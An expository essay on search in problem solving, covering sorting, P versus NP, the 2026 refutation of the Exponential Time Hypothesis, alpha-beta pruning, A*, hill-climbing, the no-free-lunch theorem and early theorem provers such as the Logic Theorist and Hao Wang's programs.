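Some games can be strongly solved without storing a table of results. Collapsi is a small two-player game whose board comes from a new deal each game. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a program that searches any position to the end in about 0.4 milliseconds. It worked through all 15,765,750 deals in 92 minutes, so storing the results would have little value.

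### Huge spaces that are easy

Checkers took 18 years to solve, but other enormous spaces are easy to deal with. A pack of 52 cards has 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷, possible orders, far more than chess has positions, yet anyone can sort a pack in a few minutes.

Comparing two cards rules out every order that has them the wrong way round. A well-chosen comparison eliminates about half of the remaining orders. Since 52! lies between 2²²⁵ and 2²²⁶, no method that relies on comparing pairs can guarantee to finish in fewer than 226 comparisons. Merge insertion, which Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, never needs more than 231. A simpler method takes one card at a time and finds its place among the cards already in order, starting with the middle one and halving the remaining range after each comparison. This method takes at most 249 comparisons.

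Nobody calls sorting a deck of cards intelligent, which is a problem for the argument that intelligence is selective search. Sorting has a test and a space far too large to enumerate, and the sorter succeeds by using information about where the solution lies. The sorter's ratio of blind trials to actual ones is about 10⁴⁸ times that of Simon's burglar with the clicking safe. If intelligence consists in using such information, sorting cards should count as highly intelligent.

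One answer is to credit whoever invented the method, since whoever or whatever carries it out only follows instructions. But that would also deny intelligence to any chess program whose builders supplied its heuristics. Minsky suggested a better answer in 1961, when he wrote that chess and the nontrivial parts of mathematics are "too complicated for complete analysis", and that without such an analysis "some core of search" must always remain. We do have a complete analysis of sorting. On this view, the size of a space matters only when nobody knows a procedure that avoids having to search through it.

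Finding the shortest path is another example. A driver who crosses a city grid of 100 by 100 blocks from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, travelling only east or south, can choose from about 9 × 10⁵⁸ routes, roughly as many as there are games of Othello. But the best route to any junction must come through the neighbouring junction to the north or west, and must follow the best route to that neighbour. A program can therefore go through the 10,201 junctions in order, keeping only the better of at most two ways of reaching each. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm extends this idea to road networks without such restrictions.

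A game with a huge number of positions can also be easy to play perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon explains that you can tell who will win if you write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against perfect play. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. With ten piles of up to 1,000 matches each, Nim has about 10³⁰ positions, a hundred times as many as Othello, but the same method gives a perfect move almost at once. When Shannon wrote in 1950, somebody had already built a machine that used this method.

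A small change in a problem can remove the shortcut. A driver who has to visit 52 cities and return home by the shortest route has about 8 × 10⁶⁵ possible tours to choose from, fewer than the number of ways to order a pack of cards. No known method for this task, the travelling salesman problem, is both exact and guaranteed to be fast on every large map. The best known guaranteed running time for an exact method grows roughly as 2ⁿ for *n* cities.

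### P, NP and unavoidable search

Complexity theory is the study of how much computation problems require. Its basic distinction is between polynomial growth, in which the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length, and faster growth. For an input of length *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP consists of those in which a yes answer can always be proved by a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Problems in NP therefore have a fast test for candidate solutions, though the space of candidates may be exponentially large. Everything in P is also in NP. If the two classes were equal, an algorithm could quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

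The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but there are far too many groups to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one. This problem is "NP-complete", as are tens of thousands of others, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, and a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all.

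Soviet mathematicians had approached the same question by studying brute-force search, or *perebor* in Russian. In the 1950s Sergey Yablonsky argued that perebor was unavoidable in finding the smallest circuit that does a given job, but his argument covered only a particular kind of algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin, working independently of Stephen Cook and Richard Karp in North America, identified several search problems as hard as any in NP. He also described a universal search method that runs all possible programs side by side, gives more time to the shorter ones, and checks their outputs. For any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, this method is as fast as the best possible algorithm up to a constant factor, though that factor can be astronomically large.

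P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two classes differ, because otherwise some algorithm could find a needle in a "mostly unstructured search space". Proving that they differ would require showing that every possible fast algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. A 2025 article claimed to prove that satisfiability (SAT), an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, requires exhaustive search, but its proof did not meet this requirement. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

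For some problems, search or something equally slow is provably unavoidable. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, with more pieces as the board grows, takes time exponential in *n*, whether or not P equals NP. Their theorem concerns arbitrary positions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't directly apply to the 8-by-8 game, which is a single finite task. A short rule for perfect play on the ordinary board could still exist, although nobody expects one.

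A recent result shows even more clearly that size and difficulty are different things. The determinant and the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers are sums of the same *n*! products, except that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. For a 20-by-20 table, each sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. No such shortcut exists for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November 2026 that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the 1970s, and many theorists considered it a warm-up for P versus NP.

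### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The 3-SAT problem involves *n* on/off switches and a list of rules, each naming at most three switches. One rule might require switch 4 to be off unless switch 7 or switch 9 is on. The question is whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying all 2ⁿ settings would answer it, but theorists have long known faster methods. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page on a site that tracks open problems, lists a randomized method that takes about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ settings to try.

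With this method, each extra switch still multiplies the time by a constant. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can avoid such growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some *c* greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

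AI models refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm, whose running time Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as

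$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where *m* is the number of rules. Both companies' results have computer-checked proofs. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, notes, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof only 18 pages long.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's method in simple terms. If 100 switches fell into two groups of 50, with no rule connecting the groups, one could count the settings of each group that satisfy the rules and multiply the two counts. This would take 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰, the same kind of saving as the burglar gets from dials that click one at a time. Hard instances of 3-SAT don't split like this, because the rules connect the switches however one divides them.

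The algorithm gets around this by constructing a family of related puzzles, one for each value of a number *T*. When *T* is 0, the puzzle is the original. At certain other values, the rules refer to different switches and the puzzle splits into teams, except for a few links that the algorithm handles separately. The counting procedure's total is a polynomial in *T*, so the algorithm can compute it at the values where the puzzle splits and extrapolate to 0.

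Dias and Lima's example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, the puzzle does not split into independent parts. Dias and Lima gradually replace switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule as *T* goes from 0 to 1. At *T* = 1, the second rule is "3 or 3 is on", and the rules no longer share a switch. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 obey the first rule and one setting of switch 3 obeys the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line with a slope of −2, so going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0 adds 2 and gives 5, the right answer for the original puzzle. In larger puzzles the curve is more complicated, and finding its slopes takes a lot of computation.

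This method will not help anyone solve an actual puzzle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the paper's own settings, even the better of its two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Dias and Lima asked when the proven running time falls below that of brute force, and they found an even larger threshold for puzzles with a bounded number of rules per switch.

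The second premise of the classical argument, that real machines cannot try every candidate, therefore still holds. But the view of how much a puzzle's structure can help a solver has changed. A solver that could not read the rules, and could only propose settings and learn whether they passed, might have to try all 2ⁿ of them, because the only good one could come last. ETH implied that, in the worst case, reading the rules could at best reduce the number of switches a solver effectively had to search to some fixed fraction of the total. We now know that it can reduce that fraction towards zero as puzzles grow, even when the rules look hopelessly tangled.

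The refutation also removed the support for many other claims of hardness, without showing that those claims are false. Fortnow points out that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every constant ε above 0, such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The new algorithms are not fast enough to violate it. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with very slightly smaller exponents.

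### Worst cases and practical cases

All these results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each length. The inputs people care about may be much easier. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, on formulas that can have millions of variables. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will ever beat CDCL.

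A CDCL solver guesses the setting of one variable and works out which other settings the rules then force. It repeats this until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it traces which guesses were responsible, adds a rule that forbids that combination, and goes back to change a guess. The new rule eliminates every untried candidate that contains the same combination, and there may be an enormous number of these.

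In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this technique to find out whether the numbers from 1 to *N* can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Such a colouring exists for *N* up to 7,824, but not from 7,825 on. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the proof had to exclude all of them. The computation took about two days on 800 processors.

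A small formula can be harder to solve than a much larger one. Randomly generated 3-SAT formulas typically stop having solutions at about 4.26 rules per variable. Near that ratio, a formula with several hundred variables can take a solver longer than an industrial formula with a million, because random rules contain few of the regularities that the solver exploits.

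## How heuristics cut a search down

A SAT solver can handle an industrial formula because each contradiction lets it discard many untried candidates at once, none of which is a solution. Alpha-beta pruning, which Schaeffer's team used on checkers, is also safe because it skips only moves that cannot change the result. Other ways of shortening a search can miss the best solution or, in some cases, every solution.

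### Skipping moves that cannot matter

Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. An evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions these scores, where higher is better for White:

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Black will pick the lowest score in whichever row White chooses, so White should play A. Plain minimax looks at all nine scores to find this out.

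Alpha-beta reads all of row A and finds that A is worth 5. The first score in row B is 3, so Black can hold White to 3 or less after B. White already has a better move in A, so the program abandons B without looking at the other two replies. In row C, the first score is 7, which is above 5, so the program keeps reading. The next is 4, which is below 5, so it abandons C as well. The program has read six of the nine scores, and A would be the best move whatever the other three were.

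In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a position once it knows that the players have no reason to let the game reach it, given their alternatives elsewhere.

John McCarthy thought of alpha-beta pruning in 1956 but did not realise at first that the simple version always gives the same answer as full minimax. Two of his colleagues at MIT worked that out. *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (Hart and Edwards, 1961) also stated a theorem by Michael Levin about the best case. If a tree has *b* options at each of *d* levels, and *d* is even, the program may need to examine only $2b^{d/2} - 1$ of the $b^d$ endpoints. The memo did not include a proof and referred readers to Levin for a demonstration.

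Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published a full analysis in 1975. Their formula for the smallest possible number of endpoints also covers odd depths:

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round *d*/2 up in the first term and down in the second. No method can search such a tree to a fixed depth with fewer. For the table above, the formula gives 5, one less than the program needed, because Black's best reply to C came second in its row.

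To prove that a position is worth exactly 5, we must show that White can get at least 5 and that Black can hold White to 5. As with the draw in checkers, that takes two proofs of about $b^{d/2}$ endpoints each. The line of best play belongs to both proofs, so we subtract 1 to avoid counting its endpoint twice.

*The α-β Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1963) shows a tree with three options at each of four levels, in which the program needs to examine 17 of the 81 endpoints. The saving grows quickly with depth. With 40 options at each of eight levels, the program examines 5,119,999 endpoints instead of 6,553,600,000,000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

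All this depends on looking at good moves first. If the program takes the rows of the table in the order B, C, A, it has to read all nine scores. Lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013) give the number of endpoints examined as $b^d$ with the wrong ordering and $b^{3d/4}$ with an average one. In the tree with 40 options, the program would examine about 4 billion endpoints with an average ordering, 800 times as many as in the best case.

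A program can guess which move is best before it searches. One common method is to search one level deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the moves that did best in the round before. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured how well such guesses worked in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. When a program abandoned a position early after searching deeply below it, the first move it tried was enough to justify abandoning the position at least 90 per cent of the time. The Othello program's success rate fell to about 75 per cent near the endpoints of the search.

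The three programs came fairly close to the supposed minimum, especially when they searched an odd number of levels. But Plaat and colleagues found that real games allow smaller searches than that minimum. Two moves may each justify abandoning a position, and one may take far less work to check than the other. Programs usually stop at the first such move they find.

A wrong guess about move order slows the search but doesn't change its result. This may be why people could not agree on what to call the method. The 1961 memo called it an algorithm and the 1963 revision called it a heuristic. Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program that learned from experience, insisted in 1967 that it was "not a heuristic at all". Alpha-beta is a heuristic by Minsky's definition, because it makes the search more efficient, but not by the 1957 definition, because it is guaranteed to give the same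 result as full minimax. It does not correct errors in the evaluation function, which affect both methods in the same way.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

Route planning has no opponent whose choices would rule out part of the tree. A program can instead estimate how far each place is from the destination. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, showed how to use such estimates and still be certain of finding a shortest path. (This is Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute, not the Timothy Hart of the MIT memos.) Their algorithm, A*, gives each place *n* a score:

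$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g* is the length of the shortest path found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. It always picks the one with the lowest *f* to explore next, and it stops when that place is the destination. For road maps, *h* can be the straight-line distance, since no road is shorter.

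If *h* never overestimates the remaining distance, A* always finds a shortest path. Suppose it has found a route of 10 miles when one of 8 miles exists. Some town on the shorter route must still be on the list, with its correct distance from the start. That town's *f* is at most 8, because *h* is no greater than the true remaining distance. The destination's *f* is 10, so the program will explore the town first, and it cannot stop while any such town is left.

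An overestimate breaks the guarantee. Suppose the town is 4 miles from the start and 4 from the destination, but *h* puts the second distance at 7. The town's *f* is then 4 + 7 = 11, so the program stops with the 10-mile route and misses the 8-mile route through the town. People sometimes accept this risk to save time. In a student presentation on the eight-puzzle, Dhesi reports that one estimate of this kind found solutions much faster than all the safe ones.

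At the other extreme, *h* can be 0 everywhere. This never overestimates the remaining distance, but it doesn't show which places are closer to the goal, so A* behaves like Dijkstra's algorithm. Higher estimates that still don't exceed the true distance generally reduce the number of places to explore. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved, under a mild assumption about the estimates, that A* explores no more places than it must to guarantee a shortest path with the information it has.

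The same method works for any problem that consists of finding a path, and researchers have even tried it on the text that language models produce. A standard test is the eight-puzzle, a 3-by-3 tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order:

```
 start        goal

1 _ 3        1 2 3
4 2 5        4 5 6
7 8 6        7 8 _
```

A safe estimate is the sum of each tile's distance from its place, counted in squares. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so the puzzle cannot take fewer moves than this sum. At the start the 2, the 5 and the 6 are each one square away, so *h* is 3.

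There are three possible first moves. Sliding the 2 up gives *g* = 1 and *h* = 2, so *f* = 3. Sliding the 1 or the 3 into the gap moves a tile that was already in place, which gives *g* = 1, *h* = 4 and *f* = 5. The program therefore continues from the position with the 2 moved up. Sliding the 5 left and then the 6 up keeps *f* at 3 and solves the puzzle, while every alternative on the way scores 5. A* generates eight positions after the start, while a blind search through all sequences of up to three moves, leaving out those that immediately undo a move, can generate 18.

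On longer puzzles, A* generates far fewer positions than a blind search. The course slides *Effective Branching Factor* give the average number generated by a blind search and by A* with each of two estimates. The simpler estimate counts the tiles that are out of place.

| Moves in the shortest solution | Blind search | A*, counting misplaced tiles | A*, adding up distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 680 | 20 | 18 |
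| 10 | 47,127 | 93 | 39 |
| 14 | 3,473,941 | 539 | 113 |

The comparison somewhat overstates A*'s advantage. Only 181,440 positions are reachable in the eight-puzzle, so the blind search must have generated many of them repeatedly. It would have generated far fewer than 3 million positions if it had kept a record of those it had already visited.

The slides also convert these counts into an effective branching factor, *b*\*. This is the branching factor of a regular tree that has the same depth *d* and the same number *N* of generated positions:

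$$N = b^* + (b^*)^2 + \dots + (b^*)^d$$

For the 14-move puzzles, the effective branching factor is 2.83 for the blind search, 1.44 for A* with misplaced tiles and 1.23 for A* with distances. With either heuristic, the work still grows exponentially as the puzzles get longer, but much more slowly than in the blind search.

### Shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. The methods people usually learn take 50 to 100 moves and require hardly any search. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, and nobody had published one for a randomly scrambled cube until *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997).

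A Rubik's Cube has 18 possible moves, because each of its six faces can make a quarter turn either way or a half turn. Ruling out redundant sequences, such as turning the same face twice in a row, leaves an average of about 13.3 moves per position. A* would run out of memory on a tree this size because it stores every position it generates. Korf used a variant that follows one path at a time and turns back when *g* + *h*, the moves made so far plus the estimated moves remaining, exceeds a limit. If no path within the limit reaches a solution, the program raises the limit and starts again.

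One simple estimate of the number of moves needed to solve a Rubik's Cube adds up how many moves each edge piece is from its place and divides by four, since every turn moves four edge pieces. The estimate averages 5.5 moves. Using it, a search 18 moves deep would have taken over 250 years on a workstation.

A better estimate came from solving parts of the puzzle exhaustively. The eight corner pieces have 88,179,840 possible arrangements. Korf's program calculated how many moves each takes to solve, ignoring the edges, and stored the answers in a table. It made two smaller tables for six edge pieces each. Any solution to the whole cube also solves the corners and both sets of edges, so the largest of the three numbers never overestimates the moves needed. This estimate averages about 8.9 moves.

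The tables took an hour to compute and reduced the 250 years to less than four weeks. Korf solved ten random cubes, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues used about 35 years of computer time to prove that no position needs more than 20 moves.

Korf's estimate saved a lot of work without slowing the growth of the tree. A complete search to 17 moves went through about 122 billion positions, fewer than a blind search needs for ten moves, but each further move still multiplied the work by about 13. The effective branching factor for the 17-move search is only about 4.4, which would wrongly suggest that searching one move deeper takes 4.4 times as long. This measure is a fair summary of how much work a search has saved, but it can be a poor guide to how much work the next level will take.

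### Hill-climbing and its mesas

Hill-climbing makes a small change to the current candidate, keeps the change if the score improves, and stops when no small change helps. It needs almost no memory because, unlike A*, it doesn't keep a list of alternatives in case its current path turns out badly. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution or even a good one.

Minsky described hill-climbing as adjusting the inputs of a black box to make its output as large as possible. He thought its great advantage was that the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Similarly, doubling the number of clicking dials on Simon's safe only doubles the time it takes to open.

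The best-known danger is a false peak, from which every small step leads downwards although a higher peak exists elsewhere. The eight-puzzle has positions like this:

```
2 1 3
4 5 6
8 7 _
```

Four tiles are each one square from their places, so the total distance is 4. Only the 6 and the 7 can move, and moving either one raises the total to 5. A hill-climber that accepts only improvements is stuck here. A* would carry on, because it explores the best position available even if it looks worse than the last one.

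Minsky thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all was a greater worry than false peaks. He wrote that a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a very large one. The landscape then consists mostly of flat regions, which he called mesas, where someone taking small steps wanders without learning anything. A safe without the defect is an extreme case, since a combination with nine of its ten dials right is as useless as one with none right.

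Whether a landscape is flat depends partly on which candidates count as neighbours. So Minsky suggested that hill-climbing might still work if different candidates were treated as neighbours, which is a step towards changing the description of the problem.

He also doubted that any one simple mechanism, such as hill-climbing, would be enough for an efficient general problem-solver. But hill-climbing has gone further than this suggests. Developers use a form of it to train language models, adjusting billions of numbers in small steps and using calculus to find the direction of each step. They score the model by the probability it gives to the right next token, which helps to avoid the mesas. A tiny adjustment nearly always changes that probability, though it rarely changes how many questions the model answers correctly.

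### Leaving options out

A program can also skip options that seem not worth examining. In 1956 Alex Bernstein was planning a chess program that would consider only the seven most plausible moves in each position. Looking four levels ahead would then produce 2,401 endpoints, compared with 810,000 using Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per position.

McCarthy immediately objected that Bernstein should use the method that became alpha-beta, but Bernstein was not convinced. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta needs only 1,799 of the 810,000 endpoints, fewer than Bernstein's selection leaves, and it never overlooks a good move. Real orderings are not perfect, so the count is usually higher. The two methods can also be combined, and alpha-beta on the seven-move tree needs as few as 97 endpoints.

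A program that leaves out moves that look bad may leave out the best one. Most simple rules would reject giving up the queen, for example, even when it forces checkmate three moves later. The risk also grows with the length of the solution. If a program keeps the necessary move 95 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it keeps every move of a ten-move solution only about 60 per cent of the time. Minsky was willing to accept occasional such failures if performance improved overall.

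Newell and Simon pointed out that generating only plausible moves usually lowers the branching factor without bringing it to 1, so it only postpones the exponential explosion. They expected intelligent systems to need other ways of guiding the search.

Modern chess programs often take a less drastic approach, searching the first few moves in their ordering to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves does unexpectedly well, they search it again to full depth. Another technique gives the opponent a free move. If the side to move could pass and still have a winning advantage, it almost certainly has a real move that is at least as good, so the program can stop searching that position. This fails in the rare positions where a player would be better off not moving. Go programs and some chess programs now use neural networks to decide which moves to search more.

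### Why search needs structure

All these methods depend on some regularity in the problem. Newell and Simon named three conditions for intelligent search. The solutions must not lie at random in the space, the system must be able to detect the pattern, and its generator must be able to act on what the system detects. An attempt to open a safe can fail to meet any of these conditions. An ordinary safe with a random combination has no pattern. A defective safe that clicks at the correct settings has one, but a burglar who can't hear the clicks can't detect it. A motorised dialler with a microphone can detect the clicks, but they don't help if it can only try the combinations in numerical order.

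Alpha-beta needs less regularity than the others. It skips part of the tree even if the scores at the endpoints are random, because the regularity it relies on is in the rules of the game, where players take turns and each picks what is best for itself. With random scores, though, its effective branching factor grows roughly as *b* / ln *b*, well above the $\sqrt{b}$ of the best case.

David Wolpert and William Macready made the need for structure precise in 1997 with their "no free lunch" theorem. They considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is then a function *f* that gives each candidate a score. An algorithm picks a candidate, learns its score, and uses all the scores so far to pick another that it has not yet tried. The theorem states that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any number of trials *m*, and any sequence of scores $y_1, \dots,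 y_m$,

$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, a_1) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, a_2)$$

where the sums run over every possible function. So if every function counts equally, all algorithms do equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores they find. Hill-climbing does no better at finding high scores than an algorithm that always heads downhill.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each with a score of 0 or 1, so that there are eight possible scoring functions. An algorithm that tries the first two candidates finds a 1 in six of the eight cases. An algorithm that starts with the middle candidate and uses its score to decide whether to go left or right also succeeds in six. Whatever the first score is, half of the functions that agree with it give any particular untried candidate a 1 and half give it a 0, so the first score doesn't help the algorithm choose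 where to look next.

The usual objection, which is sound, is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all functions. Nearly all functions are patternless lists of scores, with no description much shorter than the list itself. With a million candidates and two possible scores there are 2^1,000,000 functions, and fewer than 2^1,000 of them have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. The problems a person can state in a few sentences are therefore a tiny fraction of the whole, and the theorem is no reason to expect search to fail in practice. Wolpert and Macready concluded that an algorithm has to suit the problems it is used on.

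But a problem can have a short description and still have no structure that a search can use. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that all algorithms also tie on a smaller set of functions if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces a function in the set. Safe combinations have this property. Each possible safe gives a score of 1 to one combination and 0 to all the others, so any shuffle still produces a safe with one right combination. A million-combination safe takes only about 20 bits to describe, yet if every combination is equally likely, no order of dialling is better than any other. The burglar who tries words first gains only because owners do not choose their numbers at random, and the one who listens for clicks gains because a click reveals more than whether the safe has opened.

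## Replacing search with knowledge or a better description

Alpha-beta, A* and hill-climbing are meant to make search more efficient without changing how the problem is described. A better description, or more knowledge of the subject, can save far more work. Newell, Shaw and Simon based their case for heuristics on an experiment in logic, and within a few years another researcher solved the same problems with hardly any search by using a better description.

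### The Logic Theorist and the British Museum algorithm

The Logic Theorist, which first ran in 1956, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of the book's axioms is "(*p* or *p*) implies *p*". Substituting not-*p* for *p* gives "(not-*p* or not-*p*) implies not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so this becomes "(*p* implies not-*p*) implies not-*p*". This is theorem 2.01, which means that a statement is false if it implies its own negation.

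The obvious way to find such proofs mechanically is to start from the axioms, make every permitted substitution and replacement, add whatever follows from pairs of results, and repeat until the theorem is proved. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce all the books in the British Museum.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the target, the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by substitution. If it found none, it looked for a theorem "A implies B" in which B matched the target, and then tried to prove A. To prove "P implies R", it could also find a theorem "P implies Q" and then try to prove "Q implies R". To save time, it skipped theorems whose form differed too much from the target's, at the risk of missing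 a proof.

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, and most of the rest took one to five minutes. The program ran on JOHNNIAC, a RAND Corporation computer that performed about 15,000 operations per second.

In their 1957 paper, the three researchers estimated that running the British Museum algorithm on the whole chapter, which nobody did, would take hundreds of thousands of years. They worked out the first few steps, which produce about 250 theorems, and thought a computer would need about 16 minutes for these. Only six of the sixty-odd theorems in the chapter were among the first thousand or so that the algorithm would generate. Their best guess was that proving all of them might take a hundred million proofs.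 After the first few thousand proofs, the computer would have to compare each new result with all the earlier ones to avoid duplicates, so the time would grow with the square of the number of proofs.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces their figure. At the initial rate, 2,500 proofs take 160 minutes. A hundred million is 40,000 times as many, and 40,000 squared is 1.6 billion, which gives about 490,000 years. If ten million proofs were enough, the same calculation would give about 4,900 years. The 1958 paper also gives a lower estimate, of "hundreds or even thousands of years" for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

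Much of the total also comes from the duplicate check. An index lets a program check for duplicates in about the same time however many results it has stored. A hundred million proofs would then take JOHNNIAC about 12 years, if it had the memory, and would take a processor 100,000 times as fast about an hour. The estimate therefore reflects the computers and methods of 1957 more than any lasting need for heuristics.

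The program's success also depended on which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step, in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues left it only the axioms, it failed. When they put back only theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

### Hao Wang's reformulation

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three theorem-proving programs for an IBM 704. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) reports that the first program proved the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia*. The run took about 37 minutes, but nearly all of that was reading and printing, and the proving took less than three minutes. The Logic Theorist had taken 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and had given up on 2.31 after 23 minutes. Wang's program proved 2.45 in about 3 seconds and 2.31 in about 6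 seconds, including input and output.

The program did not use *Principia*'s axioms. It used a formulation of logic that goes back to Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s. Each line of a proof has a list of formulas on either side of an arrow, and means that if everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. This is the proof of theorem 2.45, which says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

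```
not-(P or Q)  →  not-P
              →  not-P, (P or Q)
P             →  (P or Q)
P             →  P, Q
```

Each step removes one logical word. To remove a "not", the program moves the formula to the other side of the arrow. An "or" on the right becomes a comma. Some rules produce two lines that must both hold. The rule for an "or" on the left does this, because the conclusion must follow from each alternative. When only letters remain, a line is valid if the same letter appears on both sides, as P does here. If no letter does, making the letters on the left true and those on the right false gives a counterexample.

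The program never has to guess. It applies the one rule for the leftmost logical word, and it always finishes because every step leaves fewer logical words in each line. The Logic Theorist had to guess because it used the inference from A and "A implies B" to B. Working backwards from B requires finding a suitable A among infinitely many formulas. Gentzen had shown that logic can do without this inference.

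A faster machine explains little of the difference. The 704 was perhaps three times as fast as JOHNNIAC, though the Logic Theorist was also slower because another program had to interpret its instructions. For theorem 2.45, Hao Wang put the computing time alone at under a quarter of a second. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes, almost 3,000 times as long.

Newell, Shaw and Simon knew of an even simpler method, the truth table. Theorem 2.45 contains two letters, each either true or false, so there are only four combinations to check. They rejected truth tables because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Hao Wang replied that his program did produce proofs, and that it was hard to see why they were less acceptable. "There is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife", he wrote, adding that the Logic Theorist had failed even to kill the chicken. He also considered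 it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with "a particularly inefficient algorithm".

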